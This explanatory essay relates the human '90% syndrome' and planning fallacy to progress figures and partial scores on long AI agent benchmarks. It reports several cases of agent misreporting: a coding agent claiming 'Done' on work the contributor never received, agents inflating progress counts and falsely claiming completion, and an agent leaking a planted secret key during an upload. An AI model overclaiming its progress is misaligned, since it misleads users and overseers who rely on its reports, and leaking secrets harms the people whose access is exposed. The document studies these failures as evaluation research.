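# The "ninety percent done" fallacy and the planning fallacy in reported progress on long AI agent tasks

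## What a progress figure can measure

The "ninety percent done" fallacy and the planning fallacy are errors people make about unfinished work, and researchers have studied both in human projects for decades. In the first, which project researchers call the 90% syndrome, a team reports that a project is almost finished, and the project then stays almost finished for a long time. In the planning fallacy, people underestimate how long their own task will take, even though they know that similar tasks ran late.

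An AI agent is a language model that works on a task step by step, using tools to take actions such as clicking in a browser or running commands. Agents now attempt tasks of several hundred steps, and people describe how far they get in percentages. These percentages are calculated in different ways, and some aren't calculated at all, so we need to know what each one measures before we can tell whether the "ninety percent done" fallacy or the planning fallacy distorts it.

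### Nine checks out of ten

Suppose an agent has to claim back the cost of a colleague's conference trip. It must find the receipts, compare them with the bank statement, fill in a form on the company's expense system, attach the evidence and submit the claim. A grading program then tests ten conditions, including whether the employee number is right, whether the hotel amount matches the receipt, whether the claim names an approver and, last, whether the claim has been submitted. The agent satisfies the first nine but never presses the submit button, so the grading program returns 90%.

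That number is correct, since nine of the ten conditions hold, but the colleague gets no money. It does not mean that the agent has done nine tenths of the work, because the remaining condition may need one click or a hundred. It also does not mean that a fresh attempt by the same agent has a 90% chance of ending in a filed claim.

Real cases come close to this one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to a new branch (a separate line of versions) in the main repository, while the change request followed a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the contributor did not have the work. The remaining step was probably small, perhaps one more upload.

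The expense claim also has a real counterpart in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 test tasks on a desktop computer. The agent had to claim expenses for a trip to the NeurIPS conference and a talk at Stanford. It read the reimbursement policy, opened receipts in the mailbox, looked up the employee number in an older claim, found the four travel charges in the bank account and wrote a script to assemble the attachments. It began the new claim form only at step 290 and submitted it at step 492. The result scored 76%, because the location for the daily allowance was slightly off and a few images were missing from the attachments. The submission went through but the contents were faulty, the reverse of the invented case, so anyone who saw only the confirmation number would have counted the job as finished.

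### Runs, checkpoints and verifiers

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The model cannot click or type by itself, so a program called the harness carries out its commands and returns the results. A test of an agent therefore always tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

The expense claim is a long-horizon task, meaning one that takes an agent many dependent steps, often hundreds, or a skilled person an hour or more. The dependence matters as much as the length. *OSWorld 2.0* leaves out jobs that are long only because they repeat an action or combine unrelated chores. In its expense claim, the agent fills in a form using account codes it read hundreds of steps earlier, at step 9. The benchmark's median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar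 scale for command-line tasks, with the average run taking 239 rounds of action and 89 minutes.

A checkpoint is a condition that a grader tests to see whether the agent has done part of the task. The invented claim has ten checkpoints, and *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 per task. Graders commonly test them once, after the run has ended, by looking at the files and records that the agent left behind. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) does this with three to five checkpoints per task, which an agent may satisfy in any order. If the final spreadsheet is right, the grader also credits the earlier checkpoint for reading the inputs, even if the record of the run doesn't show that step as expected. Such a score describes a finished run, so a missing tenth of the task will stay undone unless somebody starts again.

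The partial score of a run is the weighted share of its checkpoints that it satisfies:

partial score = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

Here rₖ is the result on checkpoint k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is the weight the benchmark's designers gave it. Li and colleagues weight all checkpoints equally by default and give the final goal more weight where they think the task needs it. If the submission has a weight of 6 and every other checkpoint a weight of 1, the same unsubmitted claim scores 9/15, or 60%, instead of the 90% it scores with equal weights.

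A verifier is a check outside the agent that determines whether work is valid. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the expense claim, a verifier would check whether the expense system contains a submitted claim, regardless of what the agent wrote.

### Five quantities

The unsubmitted claim can have many different progress figures at one moment, as a few more invented details show. The harness allows 300 steps, and at the last one the agent writes to the colleague that the claim is 95% done and that submitting it will take about five more steps. Another agent later takes over the draft and needs 100 steps to finish it, because the expense system rejects the receipts' file format and the agent has to convert and reattach them all. The company has given the original agent this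 job ten times in all, and two of those runs satisfied every checkpoint.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Value for the claim | When anyone can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of checkpoints passed | Weight of satisfied checkpoints divided by total weight | 90% | As soon as the grader runs |
| Share of runs completed | Runs that satisfy every checkpoint divided by all runs | 20% | After several runs |
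| Share of total effort spent | Steps so far divided by steps that the whole job takes | 75% (300 of 400) | After somebody finishes the job |
| The agent's own statement | No fixed method | 95% | At once |
| Forecast of what remains | No fixed method | 5 more steps (in fact 100) | At once, though only the finished job shows whether it was right |

The completion rate is the share of runs in a set that satisfy every requirement. Any other run counts as zero, so the unsubmitted claim scores the same as a run in which the agent never opened the mailbox. Benchmarks often report this rate beside an average partial score, and the two can differ widely. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of the tasks with an average partial score of 54.8%. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which uses the same tasks, calls the completion rate "Binary Accuracy" and the average partial score "Partial Accuracy."

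Effort is harder to measure. One can count steps, minutes, money or the amount of text the model produces, and these units can give different figures. When *OSWorld 2.0* let Claude Opus 4.8 issue several commands in one step, the model averaged 103 steps per task but 482 commands. "Percent complete" is a risky phrase because it describes a share of the total work, and that total is unknown in any unit until the work ends. For the expense claim, nobody knew the total until the second agent pressed the button.

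The share of effort can also be higher than the share of checkpoints, the reverse of what the table shows. In the real expense run, the agent had used 290 of its 493 steps (59%) when it started on the form, and it had not yet entered any expense lines. A grader checking for a correct claim in the expense system would probably have given little or no credit at that point, even though the agent had done the reading and cross-checking that the form depended on.

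The agent's own statement and its forecast are text that a model generates, and they may or may not be based on a count. The two can also disagree. The agent wrote 95%, but if five steps remained after 300, the job would be 98% done.

### The ninety-ninety rule

Programmers have an old joke about the gap between the checkpoint figure and the effort figure. Jon Bentley printed it in his 1985 *Communications of the ACM* column, *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, as the "Rule of Credibility", a slogan sent in by Tom Cargill of Bell Labs. The first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the remaining 10 percent takes "the other 90 percent". The slogan is now better known as the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, the name used in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The glossary lists it next to a maxim attributed to the British computer scientist Douglas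 Hartree, that the time left until a project's completion tends to become constant.

The joke in the ninety-ninety rule is that its percentages add up to 180. The column contains no measurement by Cargill, and Bentley told readers to take all the slogans "with a grain of salt". Cargill may not have written the rule either, since the name under a slogan was usually that of whoever had posted it. Another contributor's rule gave a figure for the time that a certain kind of testing saves, and Bentley remarked that its point would hold even if the figure were quite different. The ninety-ninety rule is therefore not evidence that the last tenth of a task takes half the time, for people or for agents. An anonymous slogan in the same column, "The job's not over until the paperwork's done", fits the expense claim better.

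### A report and a forecast

Researchers have defined the 90% syndrome and looked for it in actual projects. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe a project that reaches about 90% completion on schedule, then stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. The error is in the reported amount of work already done. In an example from Cooper's *The rework cycle* (1993), a company reports 90% completion when the real figure may be 70%, because part of the finished work is faulty and will have to be redone.

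The planning fallacy is an error in forecasting work to come. *Backward planning*, a study of predicted completion times, follows the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) in defining it as underestimating how long an upcoming task will take despite realizing that similar tasks have taken longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) stress that the fallacy combines fairly pessimistic beliefs about such forecasts in general with an optimistic forecast for the case at hand. Someone who has never filed an expense claim and wrongly guesses that it will take ten minutes is not committing the fallacy, because they don't know how long such claims take.

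An agent can make either error without the other. If it predicts before starting that an expense claim will take 150 steps and the claim takes 400, it may have committed the planning fallacy, but it could not have shown the 90% syndrome at that point because it had no work to report. An agent can also overstate its progress while forecasting the remaining work accurately. For example, it might enter two hotel bills under the wrong city, count them as finished and report 90%, but allow 100 steps for corrections and need all of them.

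Each error can also cause the other, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose an agent has used 300 steps and reports 90% progress. Dividing 300 by 0.9 gives a total of 333 steps, so it forecasts 33 more. If it has really done only 70%, as in Cooper's example, the total is about 429 and 129 steps remain. The error in the reported percentage alone makes the forecast too short by a factor of nearly four. Conversely, an agent that expects too small a total and divides its steps by that total reports too high a percentage. The two errors seem to occur together often in human projects. In *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, Abdel-Hamid (1988) simulated a NASA software project and traced the syndrome to underestimation combined with poor visibility of progress.

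### What would count as evidence in agents

To find the 90% syndrome in agents, one has to set what an agent reports against what a verifier finds at the same moment. This is easiest where the total is fixed in advance. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, give agents a target number N of items to collect or small jobs to finish, and a verifier counts the distinct valid ones. "Progress inflation" occurs when the reported count exceeds the verified count. The size of a reporting error in either direction is

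|reported count − verified count| / max(1, N)

so an agent that reports 90 items out of 100 when the verifier accepts 70 has an error of 0.20. If the agent ends the run by claiming to have finished while the verified count is below N, Cai and colleagues record a false completion. If it gives up or turns to the user without such a claim, they record premature stopping, which is a failure of persistence and involves no false report.

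Identifying the syndrome as Ford and Sterman define it would take reports from many points in the same run, not a single inflated one. The reported share would rise on schedule to somewhere near 90% and then hardly move while the agent took many more steps. A false "Done" at the end is overclaiming, which means reporting work or a degree of completion that the record of the run contradicts. Overclaiming is a serious fault, but it doesn't involve a stall. A partial score of 90% on a failed run is even weaker evidence. The grader counted correctly and the agent may have reported nothing, so any error is the reader's, in mistaking a share of checkpoints for a share of work.

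Identifying the planning fallacy requires a forecast recorded before the work began, the actual length of the run, and some sign that the agent had better information. Suppose the agent has the logs of ten earlier claims, which took about 400 steps each. It says that such claims usually take 400 steps but predicts 150 for the current one, which then takes 400. If the agent made such errors across many tasks, and most were underestimates, it would match the human pattern. An agent that gives 150 as both the usual length and its prediction also forecasts poorly, but because it doesn't know how long such claims usually take.

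Step and time limits interfere with this test. If the harness cuts a run off at 300 steps, the analyst knows only that the task needed at least that many. Dropping such runs removes the longest ones, which makes the forecasts look better than they were. The problem is not rare. The 89-minute average that Li and colleagues report comes from runs with a 90-minute limit.

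## Why human projects stall when they look nearly finished

The two causes that Abdel-Hamid found in the NASA simulation, underestimation and poor visibility of progress, are harmful in combination. A report that merely repeated the plan would be roughly right if the estimate were sound, and good measurements would reveal a low estimate early. A project with both problems can look on schedule until it has used nearly all the planned effort.

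### Reports that echo the plan

Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, found that managers tend to measure progress by how fast a project uses up its resources, especially in the early phases, because half-written software gives them little to look at. The paper quotes Baber's explanation that a programmer can't tell whether a program is 40% or 50% complete, so it is easiest to divide the time spent so far by the time budgeted. Status reports are then "nothing more than an echo of the original plan" until the program is almost finished or the budget is almost gone, when the programmer finally notices that the figure is wrong.

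NASA's DE-A project, which built software to control a satellite, shows how wrong such a figure can be. The first estimates were 16,000 program instructions, 1,100 person-days of effort and 320 working days. The finished system had 24,400 instructions and took 2,200 person-days and 380 working days. If the managers had reported progress as effort spent divided by effort first budgeted, they would have reported 90% after 990 person-days, when the project had used only 45% of the effort it eventually took. After another 110 person-days they would have reported 100%, with half the effort still to come. To avoid reporting 100% before the work was finished, they would have had to keep the figure in the nineties for the last 55% of the effort.

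The DE-A managers kept the original schedule through most of design and coding, although they could see the project growing, and added staff to meet it. The satellite's launch depended on the software, which NASA wanted frozen 90 days beforehand, so hiring surged near the end. The effort doubled but the project finished only 19% late, so anyone who looked only at the dates would have seen a modest delay. Abdel-Hamid cites the software author Tom DeMarco, who says managers keep an estimate they know is wrong because if they revise it now, they may have to revise it again later and look bad twice.

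Abdel-Hamid's model has more than 100 causal links, based on a field study of project managers in five organizations, and it closely reproduced the schedule, cost and staffing of the DE-A project. This shows that the assumed causes are enough to produce such a history. But a different set of causes might have produced it too, and data from one project isn't enough to distinguish between them.

### What happens to a finished task

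Measuring effort better would not solve the problem if some of the finished work is faulty. Ford and Sterman's model centers on what happens to a task after someone first completes it. A task is a small unit of work, such as a line of code or a steel beam.

A completed task first waits for quality assurance. If the checkers find no fault, they approve it, and once enough tasks are approved, the team releases them as a package to the next phase or to the customer. If the checkers find a fault, the people involved have to agree on a remedy, redo the task and submit it for checking again. Checkers miss some faults, so the next phase sometimes builds on faulty work. When somebody there notices, the task goes back to the phase it came from, and work that depended on it may also need changing. Faults that nobody notices reach the customer.

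Cooper calls faulty work that nobody has caught yet "undiscovered rework". Ordinary progress reports count it as done. Teams find most of it through testing or in later stages of the project, sometimes months or years afterwards.

Ford and Sterman illustrate the syndrome with two chip-development projects, which they call Rattlesnake and Python. The 34-week plan for Rattlesnake assumed that each phase would pass its work to the next and that none would be sent back for changes. At the deadline the project was apparently 79% complete. Tests of the prototype then exposed major problems, and the designers had to revise the chip. Tests of the second prototype found more problems, so they had to revise it again. Rattlesnake finished in week 81. Progress averaged about 2.3 percentage points a week up to the deadline and less than half a point a week afterwards.

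Python had a 39-week schedule and stayed close to it through week 20. It was 73% complete at the deadline and finished in week 69. Weekly progress fell from 1.8% to 0.9%, a much smaller slowdown than Rattlesnake's. The developers told Ford and Sterman that the plans were unrealistically optimistic and assumed little or no rework. Experienced managers expected some rework, but often had to plan with "stretch objectives" because their superiors believed these kept people motivated.

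### A hundred tasks

A small calculation shows how much effort undiscovered rework can hide. In a hypothetical project of 100 equal-sized tasks, each attempt at a task is sound with probability 0.7. The team checks nothing until it has attempted every task. It then redoes the faulty ones, with the same probability of success on each attempt, until none are left.

| Pass | Tasks attempted | Sound | Faulty | Total attempts so far |
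|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Second | 30 | 21 | 9 | 130 |
| Third | 9 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 139 |
| All later passes | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 142.9 |

If q is the probability that an attempt is sound, a task needs 1/q attempts on average. With q = 0.7, 100 tasks need 100/0.7, or about 143 attempts. After 90 attempts, the team has ticked off 90 tasks and reports 90%, but it has made only 63% of the attempts it will need on average. It expects to make ten more attempts when it will need about 53.

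Everyone in this example reports honestly, because the team did attempt 90 tasks and nobody knows yet that about 27 of them are faulty. An agent could make the same error if it counted each subtask as finished once it had a first result.

The size of the error depends on how much effort the rework takes. If fixing a faulty task takes half as much effort as doing it the first time, the whole project takes about 121 units of effort, and the apparent 90% is 74% of the total. If a faulty task forces the team to redo other tasks that depend on it, the true figure is lower than 63%.

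If the team left all the checking until the end, the reported figure would reach 100% and then drop to 70%. A long stall happens only when testers find faults while other work is still going on. Suppose the team finishes ten tasks a week and the testers send back ten others that everyone had counted as done. About seven of the ten newly finished tasks are sound, so the project is getting closer to completion, but the reported percentage doesn't move, and an outsider can't tell this team from one that is getting nothing done.

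Something similar happened to one of Cooper's clients, whose 1,000-person development project seemed to be between two thirds and three quarters complete. After another year and a thousand person-years of work, it seemed no further along, and the client called that year the "Lost Year". According to Cooper's model, the project could have reported 70% complete when about 30% of the work was really done, and still reported about 70% at the end of the year, when about 60% was done.

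Cooper measured the share of work done correctly the first time in dozens of development projects and found that it ranged from below 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.2, a project has to do its work five times on average. Commercial software needed the least rework, up to one and a half extra rounds. Designs for power plants, warships and other very large construction projects needed half to two and a half extra rounds, and advanced military aerospace projects typically needed at least four. Discovering a fault usually took a quarter to three quarters of the scheduled design time. Under conditions in the middle of this range, Cooper writes, a responsible manager might well report that 90% of the work is done when the actual figure is 75% or 80%.

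The figures come from a consulting firm's clients, and Cooper acknowledges that people rarely hire consultants for projects that are running smoothly. So although the 0.7 in the example above is well within the range he found, it isn't an estimate for a typical project. Cooper also measures "real" progress as a share of total effort, which is known only after the project ends.

### Starting before the last phase has finished

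Many companies overlap the phases of a project to save time. Chip designers, for example, begin before the product's specification is complete. On the Python project, Ford and Sterman asked four people how much design work was possible at each stage of the specification. The marketing representative and the product architect, who supplied the specification, thought the designers could start early. The designer and the design manager, who had to use it, thought they needed most of the specification first.

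Ford and Sterman then varied the overlap in their simulation of Python. A 50% increase let a phase that could previously do half its work at some point do three quarters of it, and shortened the project by 22%. A further 50% increase shortened it by only another 6%, and increases beyond that brought almost no gain.

Total effort also fell, from 1.55 to 1.27 times what the project would have needed without rework, even though more work rested on unfinished specifications. Ford and Sterman explain that when phases overlap more, faults surface in phases further from where they arose, so each correction takes a longer path through the phases. Later phases get ahead of the discovery of faults, and more faults remain when the project ends. Faults in the released product rose from 5% to 6.7% of the project's tasks.

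These results don't fit well with the paper's opening summary, where Ford and Sterman write that more overlap worsens the syndrome and the project's schedule performance. In the simulation, the overlapping projects finished sooner but with a worse product. A manager who tracked only the completion date would have seen the added overlap as an improvement.

The simulation also reproduced Python's slowdown without a shortage of staff. If the simulation is right, adding people to a stalled project may achieve little, because they would still have to wait for specifications, test results and corrections from other phases. But Ford and Sterman based some of the model's settings on their fieldwork on Python, so the close match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new project would be.

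### The liars' club

The reports described so far were honest. At a major defense contractor, however, the weekly meeting of project team leaders was known as "the liars' club" because everyone kept quiet about being behind schedule. Each leader hoped someone else would have to admit a problem first, which would delay the whole schedule and let the others catch up without taking the blame. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003), a companion paper on hiding known faults, takes its name from this meeting.

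People had other reasons to hide faults. Design engineers at an electronics company held back reports of problems to avoid the paperwork that a formal change required. A manager at a car manufacturer described a rule among engineers: "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution".

Ford and Sterman compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does best by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone betrays. Engineers who all stay silent protect one another. Game theorists usually want to encourage such cooperation, but here it hurts the project. Their silence is also hard to break because the same people will work together again on the next project.

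In the simulation, people who hide a fault approve the task and pass it on, but the quality of their work stays the same. Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project once with no hiding and once with all known faults hidden in the specification, design and prototype phases.

| | No faults hidden | All known faults hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Finish (planned for week 39) | About week 62 | About week 77 |
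| Total effort, as a share of the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
| Faults in the released product, as a share of scope | Under 1% | 6.8% |

Because the faults were hidden, the project seemed to advance faster through most of the original schedule. The apparent percentage complete later fell for ten weeks as testers found the faults from earlier phases.

The simulated project was about 23 weeks late even when people reported faults honestly, and hiding faults added another 15 weeks. In this model, then, ordinary rework and optimistic planning cause most of the delay. Both runs are extremes. For the real Python project, Ford and Sterman assumed that people hid half the faults they found, a figure they estimated from their fieldwork and did not measure directly.

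An agent has no career to protect and no colleagues to shield, so the human motives may not apply to it. In the simulation, though, the damage occurs whenever someone passes on a known fault as finished work, whatever the motive. Experiments on agents' own reports are needed to find out whether agents do this.

### How often managers slant their reports

Researchers who study information technology projects distinguish between misjudging a project's status and misrepresenting it. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002) calls the first "error", the second "bias" and their combined effect "distortion". In its probability model, distortion could create a very large gap between true and reported status, and the size of the gap depended heavily on bias.

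The best-known estimate of bias in status reports comes from Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007). As Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) summarize it in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, managers bias their reports on high-risk IT projects 60% of the time, and the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. That implies about 40% of reports are too optimistic, 20% too pessimistic and 40% unbiased. The estimate was based on a sample of 56 project managers and a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts. Nobody had compared a large set of real reports with the true state of the projects, and Keil and colleagues write that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown.

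For their own study, the researchers spent ten months on nine IT projects run by agencies of one US state and conducted 118 interviews with 95 people. A state oversight board audited all nine projects and had rated eight of them "green", or routine, when the study began. The researchers found misreporting in every project but one.

The managers of one project reported unfinished work as complete and moved what remained into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3", where the auditors would not look. Another team quietly dropped functions from its releases to meet deadlines. A third reported delays without explaining them, and had spent half its budget for outside suppliers by the time they had delivered 10% of the functions. The first two tactics shrink the project being measured, so the reported percentage can be correct for what remains in scope but far too high for the original project.

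Keil and colleagues describe a cycle in which auditing made some reports worse. Project teams thought the auditors' questions were unfair and became defensive. The auditors took their defensiveness for deceit or incompetence and asked more questions. In the one project without misreporting, the team and the auditors had talked early on and agreed on what the reports should contain.

This seems to conflict with *Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009), a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies. The survey found that bias was more likely in projects that were large, important or had few controls. The two findings may be compatible, since a control such as an agreed definition of "complete" is very different from a hostile hearing. But the survey relied on what people said about reporting, and the nine state projects were not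 a random sample, so neither study can settle how much auditing helps.

Keil and colleagues review laboratory experiments on why people hold back bad news. Participants read about a fictional IT project in trouble and said whether they would report the trouble. Their answers depended on factors including the climate in the organization, who was at fault, how urgent the trouble was and whether they could blame someone else. Such experiments can show that a factor influences willingness to speak up, but not how often people stay silent at work, where the boss and the consequences are real.

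The launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, showed how bad news can fail to reach the people who need it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an outside consulting firm gave a clear warning in late March 2013, and some high-ranking White House officials heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. The site opened on October 1 and worked so badly that it became a political crisis.

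### How common the syndrome is

Project researchers tend to treat the 90% syndrome as widespread. Abdel-Hamid wrote in 1988 that there was "ample evidence" for it in software projects, and Ford and Sterman call it common in software, construction, consumer electronics and semiconductors. But the three works they cite for this are Abdel-Hamid's simulation of a single NASA project, a 1982 book by DeMarco, and an article in a project-management magazine. Ford and Sterman also quote a senior manager whose company took, on average, 225% of the projected time to develop a product, but that figure doesn't show what progress the company reported during development.

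Neither of their chip projects was at 90% when it stalled, and Cooper's "Lost Year" began at about 70%, so the number in the syndrome's name is best taken loosely. In Cooper's model, where a project stalls depends on how much of its work is sound and how long the faults stay hidden. A stall at 70% should count as much as one at 95% when looking for the syndrome in agents.

The Python project is also an imperfect example because its progress curve doesn't include what managers told their superiors each week. Ford and Sterman reconstructed the curve from project records, partly by counting lines of code in successive versions of the design. It shows that the project slowed down, but it can't be used to measure how far the managers' reports were from the truth.

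*Identifying the causes of poor progress in software projects* (Rainer and Hall, 2004) avoids this difficulty by using records from the time, the minutes of status meetings at two IBM projects that each lasted about a year. The minutes partly support the rework explanation. In one project, testers made 20 of the 32 reports of poor progress, and where the minutes gave a cause, it was most often a defect or a fix. In the other project, most such reports came from designers and programmers, which fits the explanation less well.

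The IBM teams were also willing to report trouble. Poor progress made up 48% of the remarks about progress in one project and 45% in the other. The leader of the first project told Rainer and Hall in an interview that he wanted reports of poor progress, not good progress, which may partly explain the high share of bad news there. His project finished on time, in week 57, while the other took 59 weeks instead of the planned 48. Neither team often compared its actual progress with the plan, so even these minutes don't contain the series of percentages needed to see a stall.

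Larger samples exist, but they measure other things, such as whether projects finish on time. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) cites the Standish Group, a research firm, as reporting that only 20% of software projects finish on time by their original plan. A project can be late without ever having looked nearly finished, so this figure does not measure the syndrome.

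Little's own data, from the software company Landmark Graphics, come closer. Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) describes them as the only public record of how software projects reschedule. They cover 121 completed projects with 882 estimates, about seven per project. Researchers can use them to test the conventional view that forecasts improve as a project advances, and Little, in *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*, found patterns that partly contradict common beliefs in the industry. However, the data leave out canceled projects, where some of the worst stalls may have occurred. They also track completion dates, which can slip because a customer asks for more features or because old work turns out to be faulty. To find out how common the syndrome is, researchers would need the completion percentages that teams reported at regular intervals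 and the total effort each project took, for projects selected before anyone knew how they would end.

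## Partial scores in agent benchmarks

Studies of human projects rarely had completion percentages recorded against a known total. In agent benchmarks, designers list every condition for success before an agent starts, and a program counts how many are met at the end. This gives the percentage of checks passed, which may differ from the percentage of work completed.

Many agent benchmarks have reported only whether a run succeeded. *AgentBoard* (2024) introduced a "progress rate", which gives an agent credit for partial progress. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm released in December 2024, also gave partial credit but limited it. Half of the score depends on the share of checkpoints passed and the other half on passing all of them, so an unfinished task always scores below 50%. Under that rule the unsubmitted expense claim would score 45% instead of 90%. The 2026 benchmarks described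 below have no such cap. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) also defines a score that takes the best of several runs at each task, which will usually be higher than a single run's score.

### Who chooses the checkpoints

People choose the checkpoints and the weights wₖ in the partial-score formula, Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ. For *OSWorld 2.0*, a small group of trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks and wrote the grading code for them. Two people then did each task from start to finish and checked that the checkpoints covered the main steps "with balanced weights". Several leading agents also attempted each task, which helped the team find gaps in the grading. The annotators' time estimates are for whole tasks, so they don't show how much work each checkpoint takes.

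If eₖ were the measured work for checkpoint k, replacing the weights with eₖ in the same formula would give the share of the work done, Σ eₖrₖ / Σ eₖ. The partial score is guaranteed to match this share only if the weights are proportional to the work. Equal weights therefore guarantee a match only when every checkpoint takes the same amount of work. If nine equally weighted checkpoints take 10 steps each and a tenth, with the same weight, takes 110, a run that has satisfied only the first nine gets a score of 90% after 90 of 200 steps, or 45% of the work. Work is harder to assign to individual checkpoints in real tasks, because one piece of work often serves several of them. In the expense claim, reading the reimbursement policy helped with every line of the form.

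Unequal weights don't solve the problem if designers set them by importance. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) divides each task into three to six subtasks with "criticality weights" that add up to 1. One task is to repair a program that sends its database far too many queries. Finding the cause earns 0.25, a fix that reduces the queries earns 0.35, and keeping the data intact and passing the tests earn 0.20 each. Khanal and colleagues list subtasks from simplest to hardest, so the one they expect to be hardest has one of the two smallest weights. An agent that completed all the others would score 80%.

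Benchmarks also differ in whether the checks have an order. *OSWorld 2.0* tests the final state against all checkpoints at once, so agents can reach it by different routes. *CirrusBench* (2026), which tests agents on cloud-computing support, puts the subtasks of a conversation in chronological order and reports the share resolved. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) has agents direct simulated robots and counts the subgoals completed out of a required sequence. The list of subgoals is complete from the start and includes requests that the user has not yet made. A job that the user will interrupt with another counts as two subgoals, one before the interruption and one after. An agent halfway through such a mission could not calculate its percentage correctly, because it doesn't know how many subgoals are on the list.

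### Scores on *OSWorld 2.0*

In June 2026, XLANG Lab published results for seven models that attempted the 108 tasks, with a limit of 500 steps per run. Some models could issue several actions in one step, which affected their scores.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average partial score | Average on unfinished tasks | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | 224,000 |
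| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% | 260,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | 37,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | 186,000 |
| MiniMax M3, single actions | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | 71,000 |

The column for unfinished tasks is calculated from the two before it. A completed task scores 100%, so if C is the completion rate and P the average partial score, the unfinished tasks average (P − C)/(1 − C). The best agent's 54.8% combines about a fifth of the tasks at 100% with the rest at an average of 43%. Few of those unfinished tasks can have been at 90%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't describe the strongest agents of late 2026. XLANG Lab warns against comparing results across versions of the benchmark, because corrections to the tasks can change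 the scores.

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, 16.7% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and 4.8% of those between 137 and 163. None of the four models compared completed any task above 163 minutes. But that group contains only 17 tasks, and the comparison leaves out Opus 4.8, the best model. An agent with a true completion rate of 10% would fail 17 independent tasks in a row about one time in six, so these results don't prove that agents can't complete such tasks.

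XLANG Lab calls the step from partial to full completion a hard "last mile" and supports this by comparing token use. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, but its average partial score was only about 5 points higher. These are averages over whole tasks for two models from different companies, so they don't show how many tokens either model used on the last stretch of any task, or whether that stretch took more tokens than the first half.

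Other rows of the table don't fit that conclusion. Opus 4.7 used four times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and got a slightly lower partial score. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5 points higher with batched actions than with single ones, and used fewer tokens. A comparison within one model is more informative. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, so raising the limit did not help it finish more of them.

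Individual runs show that a score is a poor measure of how much work remains. In one task, an agent had to use black boxes to cover every spider in a video of a computer game, and it scored 69%. One box was on the wrong side of the picture, and others were so large that they hid parts of the scene that should have stayed visible. Correcting some coordinates in its script might have been enough to finish the task. In another task, the agent had to rebuild a support bracket in a design program from an engineering drawing. By step 126 it had a recognizable bracket, and anyone watching the screen might have thought it was nearly done. The exported file scored 35%, because the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the slots didn't match the reference.

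Even a score of 100% covers only what the checkpoints test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% on a task that required finishing a machine-learning project and uploading it to a code-sharing site. The upload included a secret access key that the designers had planted and the agent had seen in the code. A separate safety check detected the leak, but that check does not affect the score.

### Ninety near-misses

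*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li et al., July 2026) tested 17 models once on each of 46 command-line tasks, for a total of 782 runs. Most of the credit depends on hidden test cases, so the agents could not see their own scores. Some subtasks are pass or fail, while others give less credit the further a result is from a reference value.

Because few runs are perfect, the headline pass rate counts any run that scores at least 0.95 as a pass. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 tasks (28.3%) and got a perfect score on 9 (19.6%). Across all models, 50 runs (6.4%) passed and about 25 (3.2%) were perfect, so about half of the passing runs left some condition unsatisfied.

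| Final score | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more (pass) | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.75 to 0.95 (near-miss) | 90 | 11.5% |
| 0.05 to 0.75 | 401 | 51.3% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

Li and colleagues emphasize that near-misses outnumbered passes almost two to one, and conclude that many runs fail "at the last few steps or checks". The scores support the claim about checks, but they do not measure how many steps remained, and it is doubtful that only a few did in some tasks. Kimi K2.6's highest near-miss score, 0.94, was on a task to build a program that generates test inputs to exercise as much of another program's code as possible. Such programs usually reach the easy parts of the code first, and the last few percent can take longer than everything before.

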